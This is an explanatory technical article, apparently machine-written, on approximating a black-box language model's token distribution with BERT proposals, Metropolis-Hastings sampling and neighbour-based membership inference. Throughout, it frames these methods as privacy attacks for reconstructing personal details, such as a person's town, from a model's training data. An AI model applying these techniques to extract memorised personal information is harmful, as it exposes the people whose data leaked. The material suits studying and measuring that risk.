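# Approximating a black-box language model's token distribution using a public masked model

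## Masked models, next-token models and what a hidden model reveals

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the start of a sentence, it computes a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. Chatbots and predictive keyboards write by drawing from those probabilities. Most companies keep their best models on their own servers and sell access through an interface that returns the generated text and sometimes a few of the probabilities. Approximating a black-box model's token distribution means estimating the probabilities that the interface doesn't return.

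Most methods for approximating a hidden model's token distribution involve drawing up a list of plausible words and having the hidden model, the *target model*, score them. A *public model*, which anyone can download and run, often helps with this. The usual choices are BERT, which Google released in 2018, and RoBERTa, Facebook's retrained version from 2019. Both differ from the target in which text they use to predict a word, and this difference causes most of the difficulties in the field.

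### From logits to perplexity

Before a model processes a text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens: words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands of entries or more. For each entry the model outputs a raw score, the logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each logit z and dividing by the total:

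p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same constant to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because it cancels in the division. The probabilities for the whole vocabulary form the *next-token distribution*, and the logarithm of any one of them is a *logprob*.

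GPT-2 and the models behind today's chatbots are *autoregressive*, meaning they compute the distribution over tokens at each position from the tokens before it. By the chain rule, the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities they assign to its tokens.

p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Suppose a model gives "She" a probability of 0.2 as the opening token, "ate" 0.1 after "She", and "lunch" 0.5 after "She ate". The three-token text has probability 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01. Longer texts usually have smaller products, so people compare texts by *perplexity*, the exponential of the average negative logprob per token. Here the logprobs are −1.61, −2.30 and −0.69, their average is −1.54, and the perplexity is 4.64. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.64 equally likely tokens at each step. If the last token were "gravel",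 with a probability of 0.0005, the perplexity would be 46.4.

### One gap, two kinds of model

*Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem et al., 2023) illustrates its attacks with a sentence that is missing a town, "John Doe lives in ___, England". An autoregressive model predicts the missing word from "John Doe lives in" alone, so Paris, Ohio and "a" are all reasonable continuations. A *masked model* such as BERT takes the whole sentence, with a placeholder at the gap, and computes a distribution for the placeholder from the words on both sides, so "England" makes Paris very unlikely.

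That ability comes from training, in which a masked model learns to predict blanked-out tokens from everything around them. Because the model doesn't build a sentence from left to right, the chain rule does not apply and the model gives no direct probability for a sentence. *Masked Language Model Scoring* (Salazar, Liang and colleagues, 2019) instead uses the pseudo-log-likelihood, which is computed by blanking out each token in turn and adding up the logprobs of the true tokens. The total is not the logarithm of a probability, because each token is both predicted from the others and used to predict them, but it still ranks sentences well. In the paper, when the large RoBERTa helped re-rank a speech recogniser's 100 best transcripts of each recording, the word error rate on clean test speech fell from 7.26% to 5.05%. A perfect ranking would still have left 2.81%, because the correct transcript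 was not always among the 100.

Pseudo-log-likelihood is unreliable for rare words that the tokenizer splits into pieces. BERT's tokenizer, for example, splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir", and any two of these make the third easy to guess. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, show that such words therefore get scores that are far too high, and they correct this by masking the later pieces of the word along with the one being scored. Unusual surnames and place names, the usual targets of privacy attacks, are prone to the same splitting. Each placeholder also stands for only one token, so anyone using a masked model to suggest names has to decide in advance how many tokens the missing name has.

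A masked model's suggestions also reflect its own training text. BERT can indicate that an English town belongs in the gap, but it has no particular basis for ranking Liverpool above London for John Doe. A target model trained on his correspondence may have one, so the target model has to score the candidate words, even when a public model supplies them.

### How a left-to-right model can judge a gap

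An autoregressive model can rank fillers for a gap, provided that someone hands it the fillers. Write S₀ for the text before the gap, S₁ for the text after it and c for a candidate. By the definition of conditional probability,

p(c | S₀, S₁) = p(S₀ c S₁) / Σ p(S₀ c′ S₁)

where the sum runs over every possible filler c′. The chain rule splits the numerator into three factors:

p(S₀ c S₁) = p(S₀) × p(c | S₀) × p(S₁ | S₀ c)

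The factor p(S₀) is the same for all fillers, so it appears in every term of the sum as well and cancels. This leaves

p(c | S₀, S₁) ∝ p(c | S₀) × p(S₁ | S₀ c)

A good filler therefore follows naturally from the prefix and makes the suffix likely. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, give the same identity for whole missing sentences. In their example, the text opens with a hungry cat and closes with a sleepy one, and "She ate a mouse" fits between. They point out that sampling a filler from the left-hand side of the identity is hard, even though evaluating one completed text is easy.

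Some invented numbers for John Doe show how much the suffix matters:

| Filler | Probability after the prefix | Probability of ", England" after the filler | Product | Share among the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.04 | 0.0001 | 0.000004 | 0.4% |
| London | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.0006 | 66.4% |
| Liverpool | 0.002 | 0.15 | 0.0003 | 33.2% |

Paris ranks first on the prefix alone but last once the suffix is included. The two columns being multiplied also require very different amounts of computation. If the fillers are single tokens, one query after "John Doe lives in" gives the prefix column for the entire vocabulary. The suffix column requires a new computation for every filler, because each filler changes the context in which ", England" appears, so the outsider in effect has to score one complete sentence per candidate.

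Lukas and colleagues rank the completed sentences by perplexity, which can give a different order from ranking by probability. The two orders agree when all fillers have the same number of tokens. Otherwise, a longer filler can rank higher despite being less probable, because perplexity depends on the average logprob per token. For example, a ten-token sentence with a total logprob of −20 has a perplexity of 7.4. A twelve-token version with a total of −21.6 is about five times less probable, but it ranks higher because its perplexity is 6.0.

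### Why nobody tries every filler

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token fillers. Scoring them all at a thousand sentences a second would take about 4,000 years. Nguyen, Karampatziakis and Chen (2023), in *Meet in the Middle*, state that in general, finding the best filler of M tokens with a left-to-right model takes time exponential in M, because the left-to-right computation doesn't account for a bad join between the filler's last token and the suffix. M is usually unknown too.

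*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) shows that a cleverer algorithm cannot avoid the search in general. It proves that computing the sum in the denominator exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. The proof constructs an artificial model that writes m random bits and then checks whether they satisfy a given formula. The text ends there if they do and continues for one more symbol if they don't. Each next-token probability is easy to compute, but the total probability of all texts that end right after the m bits equals the number of solutions divided by 2ᵐ, so anyone who could compute that total could count the solutions. This total is the denominator for filling the gap before a fixed end marker. The theorem concerns exact answers in the worst case, for models built to be difficult, so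 good approximations may still be possible on ordinary English.

Developers can get a next-token model to fill gaps in text, but their methods require changing the model, which someone who can only query a hidden model cannot do. One method is to train the model on documents rearranged to put the suffix before the prefix, so that all the known text precedes the gap. Hu and colleagues fine-tune a model to sample fillers directly. *Enabling Autoregressive Models to Fill In Masked Tokens* (2025) describes a system that joins a masked model to an autoregressive one.

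So the outsider replaces the impossible sum with a sum over a *candidate set*, a limited list of fillers. The last column of the table above is an estimate of this kind. Its shares add up to 100% over three towns, and Manchester gets no share because it isn't on the list. *Coverage* is the share of the target's true probability that falls on the candidates or, when there is a single secret to find, how often the list contains it.

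The candidates can come from a masked model, from text that the target generates, or from an outside source such as a staff directory. If they are drawn at random, the distribution they are drawn from is called the *proposal distribution*. Some methods use BERT or RoBERTa to propose the candidates, but in Lukas and colleagues' attack, RoBERTa only fills the other blanks in a redacted sentence. The target both generates the candidate names and ranks them.

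Cost also limits the length of the candidate list. Lukas and colleagues cite prices of $0.40 to $60 per million tokens. Scoring 10,000 candidates in a 40-token sentence takes 400,000 tokens, which costs between $0.16 and $24 if the interface scores a submitted sentence in one pass. If the interface returns only the distribution for the next position, the user has to resubmit the growing sentence for each token, which can multiply the cost by about twenty.

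### How much the interface shows

Whether an outsider can carry out the scoring at all depends on what comes back from a query.

| Access | What the interface returns | What an outsider can do with a candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Probability access | The whole next-token distribution | Score it exactly, token by token |
| Top-k access | Only the k likeliest tokens, with their logprobs | Score it directly only if every token needed is among the k likeliest |
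| Text-only access | Generated text | Count how often it turns up in repeated samples |

Counting how often each word appears in a model's samples is a poor substitute for reading the model's probabilities directly. A word with a probability of 0.001 will be missing from 100 samples about nine times in ten, and its estimated probability will then be zero.

Papers use "black-box" for all of these conditions. Lukas and colleagues use it for an attacker who never sees the model's weights but can read the entire probability vector after any prompt. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, reserve the term for text-only access and call access to token logits "gray-box". Two success rates for "black-box" attacks may therefore come from attackers with very different information.

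Commercial interfaces have mostly offered top-k access or less, and what they offer keeps changing. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced in July 2025 that logprobs for the chosen token and its top alternatives were available on Google's Vertex AI platform. A developer, J_Kvt, later reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none, although the older 2.5 Flash still did. The answer on Google's forum was that this is intended behaviour for the 3.X models. On OpenAI's forum, users in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* found that GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per token, while requests for two or more from GPT-5.2 ended in server errors. These are users' tests and may already be out of date. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)* lists the logprobs setting as "Ignored".

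### What the attacker wants

*Membership inference* is the task of deciding whether a text was in a model's training data. Niu and colleagues describe the usual test, which computes a score from the text's average logprob and classifies the text as a member if the score exceeds a threshold. The test relies on models' tendency to give higher probability to text from their training.

*Reconstruction* means recovering a missing piece of a training text, for example John Doe's town, from its surrounding context. The piece is often personally identifiable information (PII), such as a name, address or phone number. Lukas and colleagues distinguish reconstruction from two related attacks. In PII inference, the attacker already has a list of candidates that includes the right answer. In PII extraction, the attacker has no context and collects whatever personal data the model can be made to generate.

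Some text is likely under any model, which is a problem for all of these attacks. To correct for this, an attacker can use a *reference model*, which was not trained on the private data. Subtracting its logprob for a text from the target's logprob removes much of the effect of general knowledge of the language. Lukas and colleagues similarly use the target model as it was before fine-tuning on private data. If an e-mail reads "Hello ___, I like your homepage johndoe.com", the earlier model fills in the name just as well, so they discard the case. They concede that this misses some real leaks, for instance when a private person shares a name with a film star.

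The attacks have two goals, learning the target's distribution for its own sake and using it to recover memorised text. These goals need different things from the candidate set. A list that covers 90% of the target's probability gives a fair picture of the distribution, but the reconstruction fails if John Doe's town is in the other 10%. A list of five towns can be enough to recover his town, even if they hold little of the total probability, as long as the right town is on the list and scores highest.

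## Sampling sentences with BERT's proposals

A sampler can fill a gap of several tokens, or several gaps at once, without scoring every combination of words. It starts from a complete sentence, changes one word at a time, and keeps or undoes each change according to a score. Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021) built such a sampler in *Exposing the Implicit Energy Networks Behind Masked Language Models via Metropolis-Hastings*, using BERT to propose the new words. Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2022) used this sampler in *Mix and Match* to write and edit text with a chosen tone or topic. Neither paper attacks a hidden autoregressive model, but the sampler's central rule needs only a score for each whole sentence, which a hidden model can supply.

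### One step of the sampler

The sampler always holds one complete sentence. At each step it does the following:

1. It picks a position and masks the token there.
2. It draws a replacement from BERT's distribution for the blank.
3. It computes a score for the new sentence.
4. It accepts the new sentence with a certain probability, and otherwise keeps the old one.

If the sampler accepted every draw, the sentences would depend only on BERT's predictions and not on the score. The Metropolis-Hastings rule, a standard statistical method, sets the acceptance probability so that each sentence's long-run frequency matches the target probability determined by its score. Below, p(x) is the target probability of a sentence x, q(y | x) is the probability that BERT turns x into y, and a(x→y) is the probability of accepting that change.

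Suppose the chain of sentences already has the right frequencies, so that it is at x in a fraction p(x) of all steps. It then moves from x to y in a fraction p(x) q(y | x) a(x→y) of the steps. If the traffic in the opposite direction is the same for every pair of sentences, the frequencies stay right:

p(x) q(y | x) a(x→y) = p(y) q(x | y) a(y→x)

This condition is known as detailed balance. Without an acceptance step, one direction usually has more traffic than the other. Say it is the direction from x to y. The rule accepts every move in the quieter direction, so a(y→x) = 1, and thins out the busier one until the two match. Solving the equation for a(x→y) gives the acceptance probability, and the minimum covers the opposite case as well:

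a(x→y) = min(1, [p(y) q(x | y)] / [p(x) q(y | x)])

The q terms correct for the mismatch between BERT's proposals and the target's distribution. The more often BERT proposes a word relative to the word's probability under the target, the less likely the sampler is to accept it.

The sampler uses the target only through the ratio p(y)/p(x), so any constant factor cancels and the sampler never needs the sum over all sentences that makes exact gap-filling hard. The two sentences differ only at the masked position, so BERT receives the same input for the move and its reverse, and one run gives both q terms. The chain must also be able to reach every sentence with non-zero target probability. BERT's softmax gives every vocabulary entry some probability, so the chain can reach all such sentences with the same number of tokens as the starting sentence, but it cannot change that number.

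### Three words and two models

Suppose only three words, A, B and C, fit a gap, and BERT and the target assign them different probabilities. The last column shows the target's probability divided by BERT's.

| Word | BERT's probability | Target's probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.7 | 7 |

With a single gap, the acceptance ratio is the new word's weight divided by the old word's. For a move from A to C the ratio is 42, so the sampler always accepts. For a move from C to A it accepts with probability 1/42. Moves in the two directions are then equally common. The chain is at A in 10% of steps and BERT then suggests C 10% of the time, so moves from A to C make up 1% of all steps. The chain is at C in 70% of steps, BERT then suggests A 60% of the time, and the sampler accepts 1/42 of those suggestions, which is also 1% of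 all steps.

The chain gives the right result, but slowly. From A or B, it takes ten steps on average for BERT to suggest C. Once at C, the chain has a 3 in 70 chance of leaving at each step, so it stays there for about 23 steps. C's share is then 23.3 out of 33.3 steps, or 0.7, but most of those steps repeat the same word. If BERT gave C a probability of one in a million, it would take a million steps on average to suggest C.

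Importance weighting uses the same numbers without a chain. Ou (2022) points out in *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* that both approaches need a proposal distribution. The outsider draws words from BERT, has the target score them, and counts each draw by its weight. Ten draws from BERT would yield, on average, six As, three Bs and one C. The weights add up to 1 for A, 2 for B and 7 for C, which gives the target's probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7.

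The weights are very uneven, though, so the estimate depends heavily on how many Cs happen to turn up. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, which for a large number of draws is this fraction of them:

1 / Σ (p² / q) = 1 / (0.017 + 0.133 + 4.9) ≈ 0.20

A hundred draws from BERT are about as useful as twenty from the target itself. An outsider has to estimate this fraction, about one-fifth, from the draws, and the estimate can mislead because it is highest when the sample misses the most important word, C. Ten draws miss C about 35% of the time. The remaining weights, 0.17 and 0.67, don't differ much, so the estimated fraction comes out at around two-thirds.

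### BERT as both proposer and judge

In their experiments, Goyal and colleagues used masked models for the score as well. They tried both the pseudo-log-likelihood and a version that adds up the true tokens' raw logits instead of their logprobs. Exponentiating either total and dividing by the sum of these exponentials over all sentences gives a proper distribution, and the acceptance rule allows sampling from it without computing that sum.

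The main baseline was Wang and Cho's 2019 method, which drew words from BERT in the same way but accepted all of them. They treated this as Gibbs sampling, in which no draw needs rejecting because each comes from the exact distribution of one variable given all the others. BERT's prediction for a blank is not that exact distribution. Changing a word changes the context of every other position, and therefore the logits there. The exact distribution under the raw-logit score would have to include these changes for every word in the vocabulary, but BERT's prediction includes only the logits at the blank.

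In free generation, the corrected sampler produced more coherent and fluent text than Gibbs sampling. Goyal and colleagues ran 500 chains of 100 sweeps each, with lengths between 15 and 45 tokens. One Gibbs sample includes "hearts fans ( 400 sculpture french rainfall fiji port". Three people rated 120 sentences on four-point scales. With the smaller BERT model, coherence averaged 1.23 for Gibbs sampling, 1.6 for the corrected sampler with logprobs and 2.05 with raw logits. The average perplexities of these sentences under GPT-2, which was used only as an external measure of fluency, were 296, 184 and 125, compared with 116 for GPT-2's own samples of similar length.

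The researchers also tested translation from German to English, using masked models that others had trained. All the samplers started from the same random sentence. The Gibbs sampler's translations got worse the longer it ran, and its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged 9.0. The corrected sampler with logprobs scored 24.7. When the researchers gradually sharpened the target distribution so that the chain settled near its peaks, the raw-logit sampler scored 30.1 on the full test set. Mask-Predict, an existing decoder for these models that doesn't sample from a defined distribution, scored 29.3, and an ordinary autoregressive translator scored 30.2.

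Gibbs sampling can also produce decent text at a lower temperature, which concentrates the draws on BERT's top choices. But at a temperature of 0.5, only 9% of its steps in free generation changed anything. Goyal and colleagues conclude that BERT's most likely words are good but that its probabilities are badly calibrated for exploring a distribution. This poor calibration matters to an outsider who wants to estimate a distribution, not just produce one fluent sentence.

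The corrected sampler was also slow. Only about 10% of steps led to a new sentence, in both translation and free generation. Masking several positions at once raised this to about 40% for translation and 20% for free generation. A correct sampler also reproduces any faults in its score. Both BERT scores rate rows of full stops very highly, so even a perfectly converged chain will sometimes produce nonsense.

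### Adding other scores

Mireshghallah and colleagues kept BERT's proposals and the raw-logit score but added further terms. For example, one term can use a classifier's output to reward positive sentiment, and another can count changed words to penalise straying from the original sentence. The sampler uses the weighted sum of these terms. The researchers call the components black boxes because the method needs only their scores, not gradients or further training. This again differs from an outsider's use of the term, since the researchers controlled all the models.

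One task was to reverse the sentiment of 1,000 sentences from Yelp reviews. An independent classifier detected the intended sentiment in 82.9% of the sampler's outputs, compared with 79.8% and 80.2% for two systems that need training for the task. The sampler changed an average of 1.8 words per sentence, while the trained systems changed about four. Giving the sentiment classifier more weight in the sampler raised the success rate to 90.0% but reduced the overlap with human-written answers from 19.7 to 15.8 BLEU.

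A second task was to rewrite sentences so that their characters act more decisively, such as by replacing "wish" with "pursue". The full sampler reached 89.4%, against 85.0% for PowerTransformer, a system built for this purpose. The comparison is not quite fair, because success meant using verbs from a certain list and the sampler's score counted verbs from the same list. Without the verb count in its score, the sampler reached 69.0%.

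The sampler, starting from a short prompt, was also compared with PPLM, which steers GPT-2 with a classifier. Human judges preferred the sampler's text 71% of the time at 12 tokens but only 47% at 50. The automatic fluency measures, GPT-2's perplexity and BERT's score, each favoured text from their own model. A public model's score is therefore a poor measure of how closely its own proposals resemble the target's text. The sampler took 8 seconds to generate a 20-token sentence, PPLM took 16, and FUDGE, another GPT-2-based method, took 0.4.

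### Putting a hidden model in charge of the score

To apply the sampler to an autoregressive target, the outsider sets p(x) to the probability the target assigns to the whole sentence. To fill a gap, the sampler changes only the missing tokens. By the gap-filling identity, the chain then samples from the target's distribution over fillers of the chosen length, given the text on both sides.

Goyal and colleagues tried something close to this while debugging their program. They used GPT-2 to score sentences and a masked model to propose changes. The samples were decent, but the two models' distributions differed so much that the sampler rejected most proposals and explored little. They report no figures. They also note that the sampler is pointless for free text, because one can draw exact samples directly from GPT-2, token by token. The sampler is only worth considering when fixed text follows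 the gap.

The number of queries per step depends on the interface. The outsider runs BERT locally and already knows the current sentence's score, so each step needs only the new sentence's score. This takes one query if the interface scores submitted text in one pass. At that rate, a chain of 3,000 steps on a 40-token sentence would send at most 120,000 tokens and cost between $0.05 and $7.20 at the prices that Lukas and colleagues cite. If the interface returns only the next-token distribution, a one-token gap at position 10 of 40 takes 30 queries per new word, one for each later token.

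Using BERT as the judge is free of charge but takes more computation. For a 30-token sentence, each proposal takes one run of BERT and scoring the result takes 30 more, so 100 sweeps over the sentence, with one proposal per token, take about 93,000 runs.

A chain is needlessly indirect for a single one-token gap. BERT gives probabilities for the whole vocabulary at once, so the outsider can take the top 1,000 words and have the target score each of them once. A chain would score many of the same words without adding any information. Sampling becomes useful when several unknown tokens depend on each other and there are too many combinations to score.

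*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) shows that these samplers can converge quickly when the proposals resemble the target. The paper's sampler draws outputs from Llama-3.1-8B that obey a formal grammar, such as valid database test scripts. At each step, it keeps the beginning of the current text and regenerates the rest with the same model, blocking tokens the grammar forbids. Blocking tokens distorts the model's distribution, and the acceptance rule corrects this.

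After ten steps, the estimated divergence from the correct distribution had fallen by an average factor of 2.1 when the sampler chose cut points at random, and by a factor of 5.1 when it regenerated the whole text at each step. The second method ignores the current sentence when proposing a new one, so it is in effect a form of importance sampling. With a good enough proposal, small local edits make the sampler less effective.

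Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, raised a model's sentence probabilities to the fourth power, which favours texts to which the model already assigns high probability, and sampled from the result. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 competition problems rose from 49.6% to 74.8%. Lowering the temperature alone gave 69.0%, so the sampler accounts for about six points of the gain. It generated nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary inference. Karan and Du warn that a poor proposal or starting point can make the number of steps grow exponentially, and that long texts make this worse, so they build the text in blocks of 192 tokens.

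In both papers, the same model produces the proposals and the scores, so there is no mismatch like the one between BERT and GPT-2. But their proposals rewrite everything after the cut, so they would overwrite the ", England" in the sentence about John Doe. A masked model keeps ", England" and conditions on it, which is the main reason to use one even though it matches the target less closely.

### When the right word is missing

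All of this assumes that C can come up. Suppose instead that the outsider has a candidate set with only A and B. The target scores them correctly at 0.1 and 0.2, and dividing by the total gives shares of 1/3 and 2/3. A standard measure of the error is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

½ (|0.1 − 0.333| + |0.2 − 0.667| + |0.7 − 0|) = ½ (0.233 + 0.467 + 0.7) = 0.7

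The error equals the probability of the missing word, and this is no coincidence. Let c be the coverage, which must be greater than zero. Rescaling turns each candidate's probability p into p/c, which is too high by p(1/c − 1). These excesses add up to c(1/c − 1) = 1 − c. The missing words now have probability zero instead of a total of 1 − c, so their errors also add up to 1 − c. Half the sum is

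½ [(1 − c) + (1 − c)] = 1 − c

No other way of dividing the probability among the candidates gives a smaller distance. The missing words always lose 1 − c in total and the candidates gain the same amount, so the distance is at least 1 − c. Scoring A and B more accurately would not help either, because B is already exactly twice as likely as A in both distributions. A short list can therefore rank its own members reliably and still approximate the whole distribution very poorly.

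Cutting off BERT's unlikely words creates this problem. Goyal and colleagues tested nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of top words whose probabilities reach a chosen total. In the translation experiment, a cut-off of 0.9 raised the BLEU score from 24.7 to 27.4. In the three-word example, the same cut-off keeps A and B but removes C. A sampler can produce better-looking sentences while losing most of the target's probability.

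### Predictions that fit no single distribution

A masked model learns to predict each blank separately, so its predictions may not fit any single joint distribution. Goyal and colleagues give an artificial example with two positions, each of which holds a or b. Given the second letter, the model predicts the same letter in the first position with probability 0.99. Given the first letter, it gives each option for the second position probability 0.5. If a joint distribution fit the 0.5s, aa would be as likely as ab, and ba as likely as bb. If it also fit the 0.99s, aa would be 99 times as likely as ba, and bb 99 times as likely as ab. Since ba and bb are equally likely, aa would be 9,801 times as likely as ab, but the 0.5s make aa and ab equally likely.

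Torroba Hennigen and Kim (2023), in *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models*, checked whether real BERT models have this fault. They masked two tokens in each of 1,000 examples from a set of short English sentences and a set of news summaries. Masking only two tokens let them compute every distribution exactly, although each example took over 28,000 runs of BERT. They applied a formula that recovers the joint distribution if BERT's predictions are compatible. The resulting distribution did not reproduce BERT's predictions, which suggests that those predictions are incompatible.

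In one of their examples, the words "man is" are missing from a sentence about someone at a casino. BERT gives "is" a probability of about 0.02 after "man", but gives "man" only 0.00002 before "is". For "man was", the probabilities are 0.33 and 0.03. A score in the style of Goyal and colleagues multiplies each pair, which makes "man was" about 25,000 times as likely as the true answer, "man is".

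On the short sentences, with two neighbouring tokens masked, the smaller BERT model had a perplexity of 75 on the missing pair when it predicted the two tokens independently. Multiplying the probabilities it gives when only one token is masked raised the perplexity to 126, and using raw logits instead raised it to more than 13,000. A method that searches for the joint distribution closest to BERT's predictions lowered it to 22. The result for raw logits is surprising because they produced the better free text in the earlier experiments. But fluency is a weak test here, because a score can lead a sampler to readable sentences and still give the original words almost no probability, and only that probability matters for recovering a redacted name.

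Incompatible predictions from BERT don't bias the result, because the score comes from the target model. The acceptance rule works for any proposal distribution, as long as it uses BERT's true probabilities and BERT gives every word a nonzero probability. Torroba Hennigen and Kim note that a Gibbs sampler without the acceptance step still converges to a unique distribution if it picks positions at random, but this distribution isn't the target's.

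This slows sampling, especially for names of several words. A sampler that changes one token at a time must pass through "Los York" or "New Angeles" to get from New York to Los Angeles, and it will almost always reject both because they are so unlikely under the target model. Masking both tokens allows a direct jump, but BERT then fills the two blanks independently. If it gives each city's word half the probability in each blank, half of its proposals are mixtures. The same independence assumption explains much of the perplexity of 75 above. The perplexity was 19 for two tokens picked at random from anywhere in the sentence, which usually depend less on each other.

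### When the models split words differently

BERT and the target may also split text into different tokens. This problem did not arise in the main experiments of Goyal and colleagues, because the same masked model proposed and scored the tokens. With a separate target, the outsider has to convert BERT's tokens back into text, which the target then tokenizes in its own way. The acceptance rule should use the target's total logprob for the sentence, however many tokens the target splits it into. The outsider cannot rely on looking up BERT's word pieces in the target's next-token distribution, because the target's vocabulary may not contain them.

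BERT can also fill three blanks with the same surname in more than one way, by splitting the name in different places. If the sampler treats these versions as different sentences, each gets the name's full score and the name comes up too often. One solution is to accept only the version that BERT's own tokenizer would produce. With importance weighting, the outsider can instead divide the name's score by the sum of BERT's probabilities for all the versions.

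Capitalization can also cause problems. The BERT models in Goyal and colleagues' free-generation tests and in *Mix and Match* produce only lower-case text. For the sentence "John Doe lives in Reading", such a model can only propose "reading", and the target will probably give the sentence a low score unless the outsider restores the capital before scoring. RoBERTa keeps capitals and splits text by the same scheme as GPT-2, so pairing it with GPT-2 avoids most of these problems.

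## Testing for training data with masked-model substitutions

A masked model is also useful for membership inference, where the outsider already has the complete text, because it can propose substitutes for existing words. *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison* (Mattern, Mireshghallah et al., 2023) uses BERT to make slightly altered copies of the text, called neighbours. If the target model assigns the original a much higher probability than the neighbours, the test classifies the original as training data.

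### Comparing a text with its neighbours

The usual membership test puts a threshold on a text's average logprob. Papers often use the *loss* instead, which is the same average with its sign reversed, so a low loss suggests membership. But very simple or repetitive sentences have a low loss whether or not the model was trained on them, and simplicity and repetition usually affect the loss more than membership does. The test therefore flags many simple sentences that were never in the training data.

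Mattern and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the neighbours' average loss. For a text x with neighbours x̃₁ … x̃ₙ and a threshold γ, their test reports a member if

L(x) − (1/n) Σ L(x̃ᵢ) < γ

The neighbours' average is an estimate of the loss that x would have if the target had never seen it. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Text | Loss | Losses of three neighbours | Mean | Difference |
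|---|---|---|---|---|
| The meeting is on Monday. | 2.0 | 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 0 |
| John Doe breeds herons in Leeds. | 3.2 | 3.7, 3.9, 4.1 | 3.9 | −0.7 |

Suppose only the second sentence was in the training data. Any loss threshold high enough to flag it also flags the first sentence, but a threshold of −0.5 on the difference separates the two. If the second sentence and its neighbours have ten tokens each, the total difference is 7, so the target model gives the original about e⁷, or 1,100, times the probability of a typical neighbour.

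### Substitutes that keep the meaning

The comparison only makes sense if the neighbours are about as natural as the original. Masking alone doesn't guarantee this. In one of the paper's examples, BERT may fill the blank after "The movie was" with "bad" where the original had "great".

Mattern and colleagues therefore leave the word in place but blur it, using a technique from earlier work on finding synonyms. BERT represents each input token as a list of numbers, and they set each number for the chosen word to zero with a probability of 0.7. BERT still gets some information about the word's meaning, but has to consider alternatives. Each substitute then gets a suitability score:

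suitability = p(substitute) / (1 − p(original))

If BERT gives the original word a probability of 0.9 and a substitute 0.05, the substitute scores 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5. The division matters when comparing substitutes at different positions, because without it all substitutes for a word to which BERT gives a high probability would score low. It doesn't change the ranking of substitutes for the same word. The attack scores substitutes at every position and keeps the 100 best, each of which gives a neighbour with one changed word.

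### A probe of one small region

The gap-filling identity shows what the target's scores measure. Treat the changed word as a gap, with the original word c and the substitute c′ as two candidates. The sum over all possible fillers cancels, so the difference between the two texts' total logprobs is

log [p(c | S₀, S₁) / p(c′ | S₀, S₁)]

The sampler in the previous section uses the same kind of ratio to accept or reject a word.

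The membership test averages many such comparisons around one text, after dividing by length. The average indicates how steeply the target's probability falls when a word changes, but not what share of the total probability any word has or how the target treats texts elsewhere in the distribution. The test doesn't need the coverage that estimating a distribution requires, because the outsider already has the original and uses the neighbours only as a baseline.

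The test needs the target's logprobs for a text that the outsider supplies, and with 100 neighbours it requires 101 runs of the target. Tests that use only generated text have to estimate these probabilities by sampling.

### Results on a fine-tuned GPT-2

The neighbours take the place of a reference model. An ideal reference model is trained on texts very similar to the private training data. An attacker may not have such texts, especially in fields like medicine, where good public data can be scarce.

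To measure how much this matters, Mattern and colleagues fine-tuned the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 separately on 60,000 news summaries, 150,000 tweets and 100,000 Wikipedia excerpts. They took an equal number of non-members from the same collections. The table gives the true-positive rate (the share of members found) when the test wrongly flags 1% of non-members. Random guessing would find 1% of members.

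| Test | News | Tweets | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | 3.50% | 2.08% | 1.06% |
| Reference model: GPT-2 before fine-tuning | 4.24% | 5.66% | 1.21% |
| Reference model: similar data, better of two | 4.91% | 6.61% | not tested |
| Reference model: other texts from the same collection | 18.90% | 13.90% | 11.70% |
| BERT neighbours | 8.29% | 7.35% | 2.32% |

The neighbourhood test beat the reference models that an attacker could realistically build, even though the researchers chose the training stage at which each reference model worked best. They trained the "similar data" models on other news categories, a second news collection and two unrelated sets of tweets.

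Mattern and colleagues also call their neighbourhood test competitive with the ideal reference model, but it is competitive only at extremely low false-positive rates. At a rate of 0.01%, the neighbourhood test found 0.29% of the news summaries and the ideal reference model found 0.16%. With 60,000 non-members, that rate allows only six false alarms.

The AUC measures performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen member looks more like training data than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is chance. The neighbourhood test had an AUC of 0.79 on news, 0.77 on tweets and 0.62 on Wikipedia, compared with 0.94, 0.89 and 0.90 for the ideal reference model. On tweets, one of the "similar data" models also outperformed the neighbourhood test, with an AUC of 0.81.

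Even the best of these rates is low for an attacker searching a large collection. Suppose 100 of 10,000 news summaries are members. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the test finds about eight of them and wrongly flags 99 others.

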